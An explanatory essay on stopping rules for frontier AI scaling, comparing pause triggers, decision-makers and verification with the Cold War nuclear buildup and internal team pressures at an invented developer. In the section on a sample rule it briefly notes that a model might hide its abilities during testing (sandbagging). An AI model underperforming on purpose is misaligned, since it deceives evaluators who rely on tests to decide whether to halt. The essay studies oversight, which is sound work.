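# Stopping rules for AI capability scaling under pressure from internal teams, investors and rivals

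## What a stopping rule has to contain

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are at or near the highest existing capability, and they work to make each generation of models more capable than the last. A stopping rule sets out in advance when that work must stop. It specifies what event triggers the halt, who decides, which activity stops, when it can restart and how to check that it has stopped. A developer can also stop on its own judgement, and developers did delay training in 2026, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). But a company that chooses a delay can also choose when to end it, so a board member or regulator learns little from one delay about the next. Anyone writing or judging a rule first needs to know which activities could be stopped.

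### How models become more capable

Capability scaling means making AI models more capable by adding computing power (compute), data, better methods and AI-assisted research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. In pretraining, a developer feeds a model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then refines this base model in post-training, much of it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalises it for bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so this training doesn't need a human grader. A finished model becomes more capable still if it computes for longer before answering, or if engineers connect it to tools.

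The models also take part in the research. Developers use them to write training code, design hardware and generate training data. The use of models to build more capable successors is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form no human is involved. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts the feedback into an economic model of a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability F grows at the rate

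dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

where K is the developer's total compute and x the share that goes to capability research. If ε is one half, four times the research compute doubles the speed of research. The feedback sits in φ(F): a more capable model does research faster on the same compute, ten times faster at the end of Gan's scenario than at the start. That scenario rests on forecasters' judgements. Nobody has measured the real strength of the loop, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found very little evidence on it up to the end of 2025.

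Nothing in the equation ends growth. Gan's capability index stops at 1 only because Gan defines 1 as AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and ends the analysis there. Real developers may run short of money, energy or data, but researchers cannot reliably predict where returns will diminish. Growth happens in steps, with each training run producing a model and the next run building on what that model and its makers learned. Some abilities appear suddenly between steps. At the end of each step, the developer again has chips to use and a plan for using them, so the decision to halt has to come from somewhere other than the technology.

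### Four actions that people call a pause

Larkfield, an invented developer, sells a model named Heron 3 and has just finished training Heron 4. Testers find Heron 4 alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks, and the chief executive announces "a pause", which could mean any of four things.

| Action | What Larkfield does | What can still go on |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Stops training Heron 5 and any other new or stronger model | Sale of Heron 4, and its use inside the company |
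| Limit on internal use | Bars its researchers from using Heron 4 to improve later models | Sale of Heron 4, and training of Heron 5 with Heron 3's help |
| Release hold | Keeps Heron 4 from customers | Use of Heron 4 to design and train Heron 5 |
| Pacing | Deliberately slows its capability growth, for instance by giving Heron 5 fewer chips | All of the above, with Heron 5 arriving later |

A release hold is the easiest of these to mistake for a stop. If Larkfield chooses it, the public sees no new product, but hundreds of researchers inside the company use Heron 4 to build its successor. Capability could even grow faster than under a normal release, because chips that would have served Heron 4's customers are free for research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise argues that holding finished models back for longer is not pacing, because capabilities still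 grow as fast as before. A training halt looks different to customers, who could keep using the present models even if developers stopped building stronger ones tomorrow, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out.

A limit on internal use may take the form of a waiting period, a set time during which staff may not use a new model to make later ones more capable. Pacing may take the form of a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a developer may spend on a given activity, such as capability research. A developer under a fixed cap could still build stronger models, though more slowly, because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly two to six each year.

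Writers use different terms, so it is safer to ask which activity stops than to argue over the label. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" for a worldwide ban covering both dangerous development and deployment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, rejects stopping or pausing and argues for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms that each choose a speed between zero ("pausing") and one ("racing"), yet the strategy they call "pacing" includes periods at zero.

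The choice of activity also determines which danger shrinks. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which accumulates each month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. A training halt removes the second danger while it lasts, but not the first. Suppose Heron 4, which is on sale, carries a one per cent chance of catastrophe per month (an illustrative rate). After a twelve-month training halt, the accumulated probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent, unless safety research has lowered the monthly rate in the meantime. Pacing without extra safety work spreads the same capability gains over more months, which increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. The rule should therefore specify what the developer does with the chips and time it frees.

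### The five parts

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the legal power to stop a technology into four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez writes about AI systems already in operation, where a halt at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Training is physically simpler to stop because it takes place in data centres that the developer owns or rents. The questions of authority and evidence are almost the same for a developer's stopping rule, which needs five parts to answer them.

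The trigger is the measured event or level that puts the rule into effect. Often it is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards or halt. Developers publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, which also set out safeguards and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, development or deployment should stop until they do. It also recommends a margin below the feared level, because dangerous abilities can arrive unexpectedly. A threshold does little to constrain a developer if outsiders cannot audit it or compare it with others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that a company can then justify the speed it has chosen while claiming much the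 same safety commitments as its competitors.

A stopping rule should also name the person or body that decides, and give them a duty to act. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about steps as serious as pausing, and leave unclear who has the final say. Under such wording, a trigger can be met without anyone having to act. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a design for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), is more definite. It lets the President order an immediate halt to training and gives a designated individual inside the project the authority to carry out the order.

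The rule must specify which of the four actions above it halts, in enough detail that "training" cannot be read to mean only pretraining. Drafters most often leave out the condition for resuming. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, found binding stopping requirements in only seven, and found none with a complete account of when operation may resume. *Safety Features* addresses this gap by making stopping the default. At set checkpoints, the first of them before pretraining begins, technical teams must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given model or training run is acceptably safe. Work proceeds only if the teams make this case and a board approves it by a supermajority, whereas under an ordinary trigger work continues until somebody proves there is a problem.

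The evidence needed to check compliance depends on the activity being restricted, as Gan's list of pacing rules shows. For a pause in research, a checker has to confirm that the company is using no compute to train or improve models. For a delay on internal use, the checker needs to know which model the researchers are using, and for a limit on shares of compute, how the company classifies what its chips are doing. A ceiling on the danger itself is much harder to check, because somebody has to estimate the danger first. Much of this evidence exists only inside the company, which is why there is interest in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

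Larkfield's complete rule might read as follows. An outside laboratory designs and runs a test in which a Heron model tries to break into ten test networks. If the model breaks into three or more without human help, the chief safety officer must, within 48 hours, halt all training of Heron models, including reinforcement learning, and bar staff from using the tested model in capability research. Work resumes only when two-thirds of the board accept a safety case that the laboratory has reviewed in writing. Until then, an embedded evaluator inspects the data centres' job records every week and reports to the board and the regulator.

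Small deletions would ruin the rule. Without the outside laboratory, people who want Heron 5 could pick the test networks. Without the words "reinforcement learning included", Larkfield could go on raising Heron 4's abilities for months while claiming to have halted. Even the complete rule has weaknesses. Three out of ten is an arbitrary number. A model might also hide what it can do, which is known as sandbagging, so a low score is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

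### Fixed and relative criteria

Larkfield's three networks out of ten is a fixed criterion, a stopping point defined without reference to what rivals have. A fixed criterion can still change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the level of capability that counts as safe rises at a steady rate as safety research advances, but neither firm's progress affects it. A relative criterion depends on what rivals have, so it moves as they advance. One example is the responsible-sounding "We will stop when we are safely ahead."

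If two rival companies each promise to stop once they lead by ten points on some scale of capability, the promises can never stop both at once. When Larkfield stands at 60 and Corvane at 50, Larkfield stops and Corvane keeps going. Once Corvane reaches 51, Larkfield's lead is only nine, so it starts again. From then on Larkfield advances whenever Corvane does, and Corvane's promise gives it no reason to stop. The same is true at 160 and 150, because the promises depend only on the size of the lead. If Larkfield's lead is L, Corvane's is −L, and L and −L cannot both be ten or more, so at least one company is always free to continue. Both will stop only because of something outside the promises, such as a shortage of chips, a government order or an accident.

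Secrecy makes this worse. Each company can see the models its rival has released but has to guess at the ones still kept internal. A cautious company guesses high, so it needs a larger lead to feel safe. Fudenberg and Koh find a related effect when capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking a shared slowdown more tempting. The Systems Thinker's *Escalation* traces price wars and advertising wars to the same cause, a measure of success that sets one side against the other, and arms programmes show the same pattern.

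Fixed criteria also have a drawback. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on the most capable model in existence, whoever owns it. If Larkfield halts at its fixed level and Corvane continues past it, the shared danger keeps rising and Larkfield falls behind. That is a serious argument for paying some attention to rivals, and some relative criteria do allow companies to stop. For example, "We will stop if Corvane stops" allows both companies to stop at once, though it equally allows both to keep scaling while each waits for the other. Stelling and colleagues see a slower hazard in safety standards that developers set by reference to competitors, which can weaken across the whole industry together.

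A relative criterion can also slip into the conditions for ending a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leading firm pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Such a pause can start for a sound reason and end because a rival has caught up, even though the original danger is unchanged.

### Five questions to put to any claimed stopping rule

1. Trigger: what result would set the rule off, and would that result still count if a rival released a stronger model tomorrow?
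2. Decision-maker: who has to act, by when, and who can overrule them?
3. Activity halted: on the morning after the halt, what may staff still do with the newest model and with the chips?
4. Condition for resuming: what must someone show before work restarts, who judges it, and does work stay stopped if nobody shows it?
5. Check on compliance: who, other than the people who want to continue, can see whether the work has stopped, and what records do they see?

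## How weapons programmes outgrew their stated purpose

The United States began its atomic bomb project because it feared Germany would build a bomb first. Twenty-two years after Germany's defeat, it had 31,255 nuclear warheads. By then its officials justified the arsenal by the need to deter the Soviet Union, though the Pentagon's own analysts thought a few hundred large warheads would be enough for that if they reached their targets. Several people, including a president and a defence secretary, had tried to set an end point for the buildup. Many of the memoranda in which officials argued over these attempts are now public, so readers can see in some detail where the attempts went wrong.

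### When the first purpose disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, left in December 1944 after learning late that year that Germany had given up its own attempt. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the theory was right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few agreed that the work should have ended but feared for their careers. He also remembered General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing forty years later, but Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge.

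The Manhattan Project was meant to counter the German threat, but when that threat disappeared, nobody was required to reconsider whether the project should continue. Each scientist could only decide whether to leave.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American warheads, then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. The committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it. Six members wanted the United States never to build the weapon, because its power had no natural limit and it might become an instrument of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting all countries to pledge not to develop it. They argued that a country that broke the pledge would have to test its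 bomb, that others could probably detect the test, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

The Fermi and Rabi proposal comes close to a stopping rule. It specified the activity to halt and a way to check compliance, and a detected test would have been an obvious reason to resume. But the committee could not impose it, and President Truman ordered the work to proceed in January 1950. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), the arsenal's total explosive power grew from 73 megatons in 1953 to 9,189 in 1956 (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken restraint for a trick or stupidity.

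### The warhead count

The American figures below are official, and those for years after 1961 come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, so the Soviet figures are outside estimates. The last of these comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington.

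| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,129 |
| 1967 | 31,255 (peak) | |
| 1970 | 26,008 | 11,643 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,055 |
| 1980 | 24,104 | 30,062 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 39,197 |
| 1986 | 23,317 | over 40,700 (peak) |

The American stockpile grew fastest between 1958 and 1960, from 7,345 warheads to 18,638, although the Soviet Union had fewer than a tenth as many in 1960. The stockpile's total explosive power peaked that year at 20,491 megatons and had dropped to 12,786 by 1967, while the number of warheads rose by two-thirds. Officials working under a cap on megatons could have reported steady progress while the number of warheads grew to its highest level.

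Most of these warheads were meant for battlefields, war at sea or air defence rather than for attacking Soviet cities or missile bases. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, compiled by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, classes 20,085 of 27,297 warheads in 1962 as non-strategic, up from 857 in 1955. (Its 1962 total is somewhat above the official 25,540.) The best-documented disputes over how much was enough were about strategic weapons, which made up about a quarter of the arsenal. The rest grew with much less argument.

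### A fixed list and a growing list

In the 1950s the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, held most of the strategic mission, and the Air Force took the largest share of the defence budget. The Navy was building a competitor, the Polaris missile, to launch from submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted a force just large enough to destroy a "finite" list of major Soviet cities and command centres. In early 1960 Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, heard that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, enough to destroy all of Russia. By his account, reported in History News Network's *A Moment in Cold War History*, he asked defence officials why the country also needed other missiles, bombers and overseas bases, and they replied that this was someone else's problem.

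The Air Force also wanted to destroy Soviet weapons before they could reach America. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former Air Force chief, called for a heavy force to destroy the critical parts of the Soviet long-range nuclear arsenal. He wrote that any error in judgement should be on the safe side. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces how the argument developed afterwards.

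Twining's aim makes sense, since a bomber destroyed on its runway cannot reach New York. But a target list made of enemy weapons is a relative criterion, and it grows whenever the enemy builds. If each side wants two missiles for every missile the other has, to be confident of destroying it, they cannot both succeed, just as Larkfield and Corvane could not each lead the other by ten points. Burke's list had an end because the number of Soviet cities did not grow in response to American submarines.

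Burke's position also suited the Navy. Its Polaris missiles were too inaccurate to destroy well-protected military targets, but it could cover a list of cities by itself. Burke also fought to keep aircraft carriers in the war plan. These interests do not make his argument wrong or weaken the Navy's warning, described in the National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?* (2021), that vulnerable missile silos on high alert could frighten an enemy into attacking first. But the people best placed to argue for a limit on the Air Force were competing with it for the same money, which made them easy to dismiss. When Burke asked for a trial period for the new planning system, Twining told Eisenhower that the Navy would sabotage it.

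### The first joint war plan

By the late 1950s several commands were assigning nuclear weapons to the same targets. The Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, was meant to remove the duplication. In Burr's account, launching the full force before a Soviet attack would have delivered over 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, including at least 130 cities.

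In November 1958, Eisenhower heard a briefing on a retaliatory strike that put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He wanted something smaller, objecting that there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure, and ordered a study of which targets would best deter an attack. The study group concluded that only an "optimum mix" of military and urban targets would let the United States "prevail" in a nuclear war. This went beyond his question, since winning a war takes far more weapons than deterring one, but he still approved the optimum mix in February 1960.

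He then accepted a plan under which SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, directed the staff that drew up the target list and planned the attack. He did so partly because SAC had powerful computers. A Navy inquiry that October found that SAC used computers for less than 5 per cent of the targeting work, but by then the staff was in place. From late November, the Joint Chiefs had only a few weeks to review the staff's work.

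The size of the force followed largely from one technical setting, the required probability of destroying each target. Burr infers from partly censored papers that the plan demanded a 90 per cent chance of severe damage to nuclear targets. If one weapon has a chance p of doing the damage and the weapons succeed or fail independently, n weapons will all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To reach a required probability P, planners need

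n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

Because n is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure, the last few percentage points require many more weapons. A requirement of 70 per cent takes about half as many weapons as one of 90 per cent, and 99 per cent takes exactly twice as many as 90. Changing the percentage could therefore halve or double the number of weapons required, even if nothing changed in the Soviet Union. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, gave the same ratios to the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in February 1961. For 202 targets the planners had demanded 97 per cent, which by this formula takes about one and a half times as many weapons as 90 per cent.

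The reviewers found other assumptions that raised the number of weapons required. The planners counted only blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation, and gave no credit for a weapon that missed its target, though Burke pointed out that the misses would kill many people too. By the plan's criteria, a city like Nagasaki, which one 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed in 1945, needed three 80-kiloton bombs. General George Decker, the Army's chief, objected that the planners had simply assigned all the weapons they had, so the plan reflected the forces available more than any objective. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited SAC's headquarters and questioned whether the damage criteria were creating unjustified requirements for still more forces. A Defense Atomic Support Agency study found that the alert force, the part kept ready for immediate launch, met the required damage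 to industrial complexes without greatly exceeding it, but the agency had measured the plan against the same criteria the critics disputed.

Eisenhower told an aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him, and said he wanted to reduce it to what deterrence needed. By then his term was nearly over, and SIOP-62 took effect in April 1961. David Rosenberg, the historian whose work Burr summarises, presents him as sharing the critics' concern but unable to change the outcome. That may be too kind, since Eisenhower had the authority to reject the optimum mix and approved it. Much of the surviving evidence also comes from Burke's files, so it shows SAC mainly as its rivals saw it, although Kistiakowsky had no service to promote and reached much the same view.

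### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union might soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Air Force's predictions were the highest. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap", but the United States was actually ahead. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates Soviet strategic warheads year by year. Subtracting those on bombers and submarines leaves two for intercontinental missiles at the end of 1960 and ten at the end of 1961. The NRDC table gives the United States 13 and 60.

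By September 1961, satellite photographs had largely disproved the forecast of a Soviet lead in missiles, yet the Kennedy administration went on with a large expansion of its own missile force. Soviet secrecy and Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about missile production were partly to blame for the original fear. But Congress, contractors and the armed services had already made plans around the forecast, and those plans stayed in place after it was corrected.

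### Assured destruction as a stopping rule

McNamara found SIOP-62's expected damage excessive and the Air Force's requests open-ended. Power had wanted as many as 10,000 Minutemen, the new intercontinental missiles kept ready in underground silos. McNamara responded with a test called assured destruction. American forces had to be able to inflict a set level of damage on the Soviet Union after absorbing a surprise attack, and any weapons beyond those needed to do so required another justification. A memorandum of December 1963 gave 30 per cent of the population, half of industrial capacity and 150 cities as an example of that level. By 1968 McNamara was using a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry.

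Alain Enthoven, who ran McNamara's office of systems analysis, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith explained the reasoning in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They calculated the damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads, or their equivalent, arriving on Soviet territory:

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 30% | 76% |
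| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 47% | 77% |

Doubling the delivered force from 400 to 800 would destroy one more percentage point of Soviet industry. McNamara could therefore answer each request for more Minuteman missiles by asking what they would add. The Minuteman force reached 1,000 missiles in April 1967 and went no higher.

The assured-destruction test had strengths as a stopping rule. It set a numerical level and named an official with authority over the budget, and the limit on missiles held. Several critics doubt that the test was the reason. Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that the administration settled the rough size of the force by bargaining in 1961 and 1962, before McNamara had formulated assured destruction. David Halberstam's account in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) is consistent with this. McNamara agreed with White House advisers that 450 missiles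 would do as well as 950, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress. If Ball is right, the test helped maintain a limit that political bargaining had already set. The test was still useful, because such a limit can be renegotiated every year, and the table of damage gave McNamara's successors a reason to refuse.

Others attacked the level itself. Enthoven and Smith accepted that diminishing returns had influenced the choice, so the figures reflected what additional warheads would achieve more than what Soviet leaders feared. President Nixon objected in 1970 to a policy that might leave a president no option but to order the mass killing of enemy civilians. Air Force planners had never adopted the test for targeting. It governed how many missiles Congress would pay for, but the plans for using them still covered long lists of military targets. History News Network's *U.S.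 nuclear war plan from 1960 was condemned by scientists* (2007) describes the first war plan revised under McNamara as still massively destructive.

A relative element also remained inside the fixed criterion. The 400 warheads had to arrive, and how many would arrive depended on the Soviet Union. If s is the share of warheads that survive a first strike, r the share that work and d the share that get past Soviet defences, the force N must satisfy

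N × s × r × d ≥ 400

Suppose 1,000 weapons are enough if half survive, 80 per cent of those work and all the working ones get through. If planners fear a Soviet missile defence that could stop half, they need 2,000 to inflict the same damage. McNamara's analysts deliberately planned against a greater threat than intelligence expected. That was prudent for a force whose failure could mean national destruction, but it let anyone with a frightening forecast justify more weapons.

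### More warheads on the same launchers

A forecast of a Soviet missile defence helped to justify the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) explains why MIRV met so little resistance. The Air Force could cover more targets, the Navy gained a larger role for its submarines, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could offer both services something while refusing to buy more missiles.

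Minuteman III, which carried up to three warheads, went on alert in August 1970. Norris and Cochran record that by July 1975 the Air Force had 550 of them and 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs, which together could carry 2,100 warheads. The Navy put Poseidon missiles, with up to ten warheads each, on 31 submarines. With 16 missiles per submarine and a likely average of nine warheads per missile, the submarines carried about 4,500 warheads. The number of strategic warheads rose, but the total American stockpile fell after 1967 because older weapons were leaving it.

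Early arms control also left room for arsenals to grow. The American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers, but Norris and Cochran estimate that Soviet strategic warheads went from 2,550 at the end of that year to 6,700 at the end of 1979. The negotiators had limited what satellites could count, which included silos and submarines but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. Even American intelligence was unsure how many warheads each Soviet missile carried. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, note that arms agreements traditionally ignored non-strategic and non-deployed warheads, and did not require anyone to destroy a warhead.

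The limits did constrain the weapons they covered. In 1985 the United States deactivated the submarine *Sam Rayburn* to stay under the ceiling on multiple-warhead missiles set by a treaty it had never ratified. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further, eliminating a whole class of missiles and sending inspectors to verify it. One of the largest cuts needed no treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was taking the Minuteman II off alert, and the Air Force finished the job the next day. He also withdrew most non-strategic weapons from service, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, soon announced cuts of his own. The number of American non-strategic weapons has since fallen by more than 90 per cent, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Bush had the same formal authority as Eisenhower, but by 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing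 and few people still insisted on the weapons.

### Biological weapons: one country stops

In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defensive research, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. He did not wait for any other country to do the same. Officials had concluded that the weapons were unreliable on a battlefield, that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that American development might teach poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. These reasons held whatever the Soviet Union did, so the criterion was fixed. It also helped that germ weapons belonged mainly to the Army's Chemical Corps, which was small and had far less influence than SAC.

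The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then enlarged its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a secret enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Defectors began exposing the programme in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

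Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had hidden their programme instead of ending it. The lack of inspections left them no good way to find out, and it also protected their own work from discovery. The American decision was still sound on its own terms, since the weapons added little to American security even with a large Soviet programme running. A country or company that stops because the activity isn't worth having can tolerate a rival's cheating, but if it stops only on condition that the rival does too, it needs to be able to inspect the rival's laboratories.

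### Internal pressure or a rational race?

The nuclear build-up has two main explanations. On the bureaucratic account, which Rosenberg's history supports, military services and laboratories sought missions, money and freedom from rivals, and used the threat to justify this. On the strategic account, each government responded reasonably to an enemy it could neither trust nor fully observe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, because each side's precautions look to the other like preparations for attack.

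York's arithmetic is the best evidence for the bureaucratic account. Officers whose own forces depended on the result could double the requirement by choosing a different percentage, even if the Soviet arsenal stayed the same. The timing also fits, since American numbers grew fastest when the United States was ahead by more than ten to one. But the strategic account can explain the timing too. Eisenhower's government relied on nuclear weapons because it believed that Soviet armies could overrun Western Europe, and warheads were cheaper than divisions. That was a reason to build thousands of battlefield weapons regardless of how many warheads the Soviets had. It also came from the White House, so the services alone don't explain the whole build-up.

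Simple versions of the strategic account also do not easily explain why the Soviet total more than tripled between 1970 and 1985 while the American total fell by a tenth. Defenders can reply that Moscow was responding to the accuracy of American missiles, to China, or to its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Each reply is plausible, but a theory is hard to test if its defenders can choose the stimulus afterwards. Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had mostly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. On those figures, exaggerated fear cannot explain the decade after the missile gap.

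The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters sometimes admit. Rivalry explains why neither government would stop alone and why officials who invoked the enemy were listened to. It doesn't explain why the requirement was 90 per cent, or why SAC's commander ran the staff that calculated it, and those choices accounted for much of the number of weapons. Soviet decisions are far less well documented, so the bureaucratic account is much better supported for Washington than for Moscow. A stopping rule would need to address both rivalry and internal pressure, since an agreement with a rival or an internal reform would each remove only one of them. MIRV, for example, survived a launcher freeze because people on both sides of the agreement wanted it.

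### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Are You Really in a Race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) uses the German bomb and the missile gap as warnings to people who work on AI. In each case, well-informed, well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology to win a race that their opponent was barely running. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) draws on deterrence to argue that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to dominate them. It calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race, but warns that competition could lead militaries to cut corners on safety.

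The comparison is weakest on ownership and money. Private firms build the leading AI models and sell access to them, whereas the Air Force had one customer, and Congress could refuse to pay. A warhead also earned nothing once it was built. An AI model brings in revenue and does useful work every day, so customers would notice what they lose in a halt. Rivalry between teams within a developer may resemble rivalry between the military services, but the weapons record is not enough to establish that it does.

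Verification is harder as well. The parties could count missile silos by satellite, but they still lost track of warheads. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and counting models would not show how capable they are. Data centres are easier to find than model files, so they are the closest equivalent to missile launchers. Counting them has the same weakness as counting launchers, because better methods can get more capability from the same chips, much as MIRV put more warheads on the same missiles. Unlike warheads, models can also help to build their successors.

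McNamara's test also depended on diminishing returns, which AI may lack. Beyond 400 delivered warheads, the damage curve was nearly flat, so his analysts could show a general that the next weapon would add almost no damage. No comparable curve exists for AI capability, and a developer's staff can usually name something valuable that the next model would do. A rule for stopping them has to be based on the danger of that model, because nobody can promise that it will be useless.

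## Which teams inside a developer push for expansion

Staff at an AI developer want different things from the next model depending on which team they work in. At Larkfield, the pretraining team wants to build Heron 5 because large training runs are its job. The sales team wants it because customers complain about Heron 4's mistakes. Both teams will object to a halt, though they may rarely speak to each other, so anyone judging a stopping rule needs to know what each team stands to gain or lose.

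| Team | What it gains from Heron 5 | What it loses in a training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next big run, with the chips and standing that go with it | Its main task |
| Reinforcement learning | A stronger base model to refine | Most of its work |
| Product | New features and a launch to plan around | Little at first, more once a rival releases something better |
| Sales | An answer to customers who are considering Corvane | Deals that depend on promised improvements |
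| Infrastructure | A reason to build larger data centres | A use for chips it has already ordered |
| Safety | A stronger model to study, and better AI help with research | Little, and it gains time to study Heron 4 |
| Security | A better tool for finding flaws in Larkfield's own software | Little, and it gains time to fix them |

These entries are inferences from each team's job, and plenty of people disagree with their own team's interest. At a real company, each team's performance targets, bonus criteria and last request for chips would be better evidence. Safety and security staff, in the bottom two rows, don't always want to slow down, though outsiders tend to assume they do. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a scale Amodei called typical of AI-driven searches across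 the industry. Such results give a security team its own reason to want a stronger model.

### Competition for chips

Teams compete most directly over compute. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers and, by the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so the sales team could probably have sold much of the compute that researchers were using. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split.

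Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described on a podcast how the company allocates its chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, then head of applications, divided the chips between research and products, and the heads of research divided the research share. Brockman called the work "pain and suffering" because so many of the competing proposals were good.

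Good proposals can add up to an expansion that nobody proposed. Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 chips and its teams ask for 130,000. The chief executive trims every request and, to avoid the same quarrel next year, tells the infrastructure team to order 30,000 more chips. The order has to be placed early (Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead). When the chips arrive, the pretraining team plans a larger run to use them, the product team schedules a launch around the resulting model, and the sales team signs contracts that rely on the launch. At the next meeting, the teams ask for more than 130,000 chips. Nobody at Larkfield has asked whether its models should become more capable, but anyone who now proposes a halt has to explain it to four teams whose plans depend on each other. Missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) suited both the Air Force and the Navy in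 much the same way.

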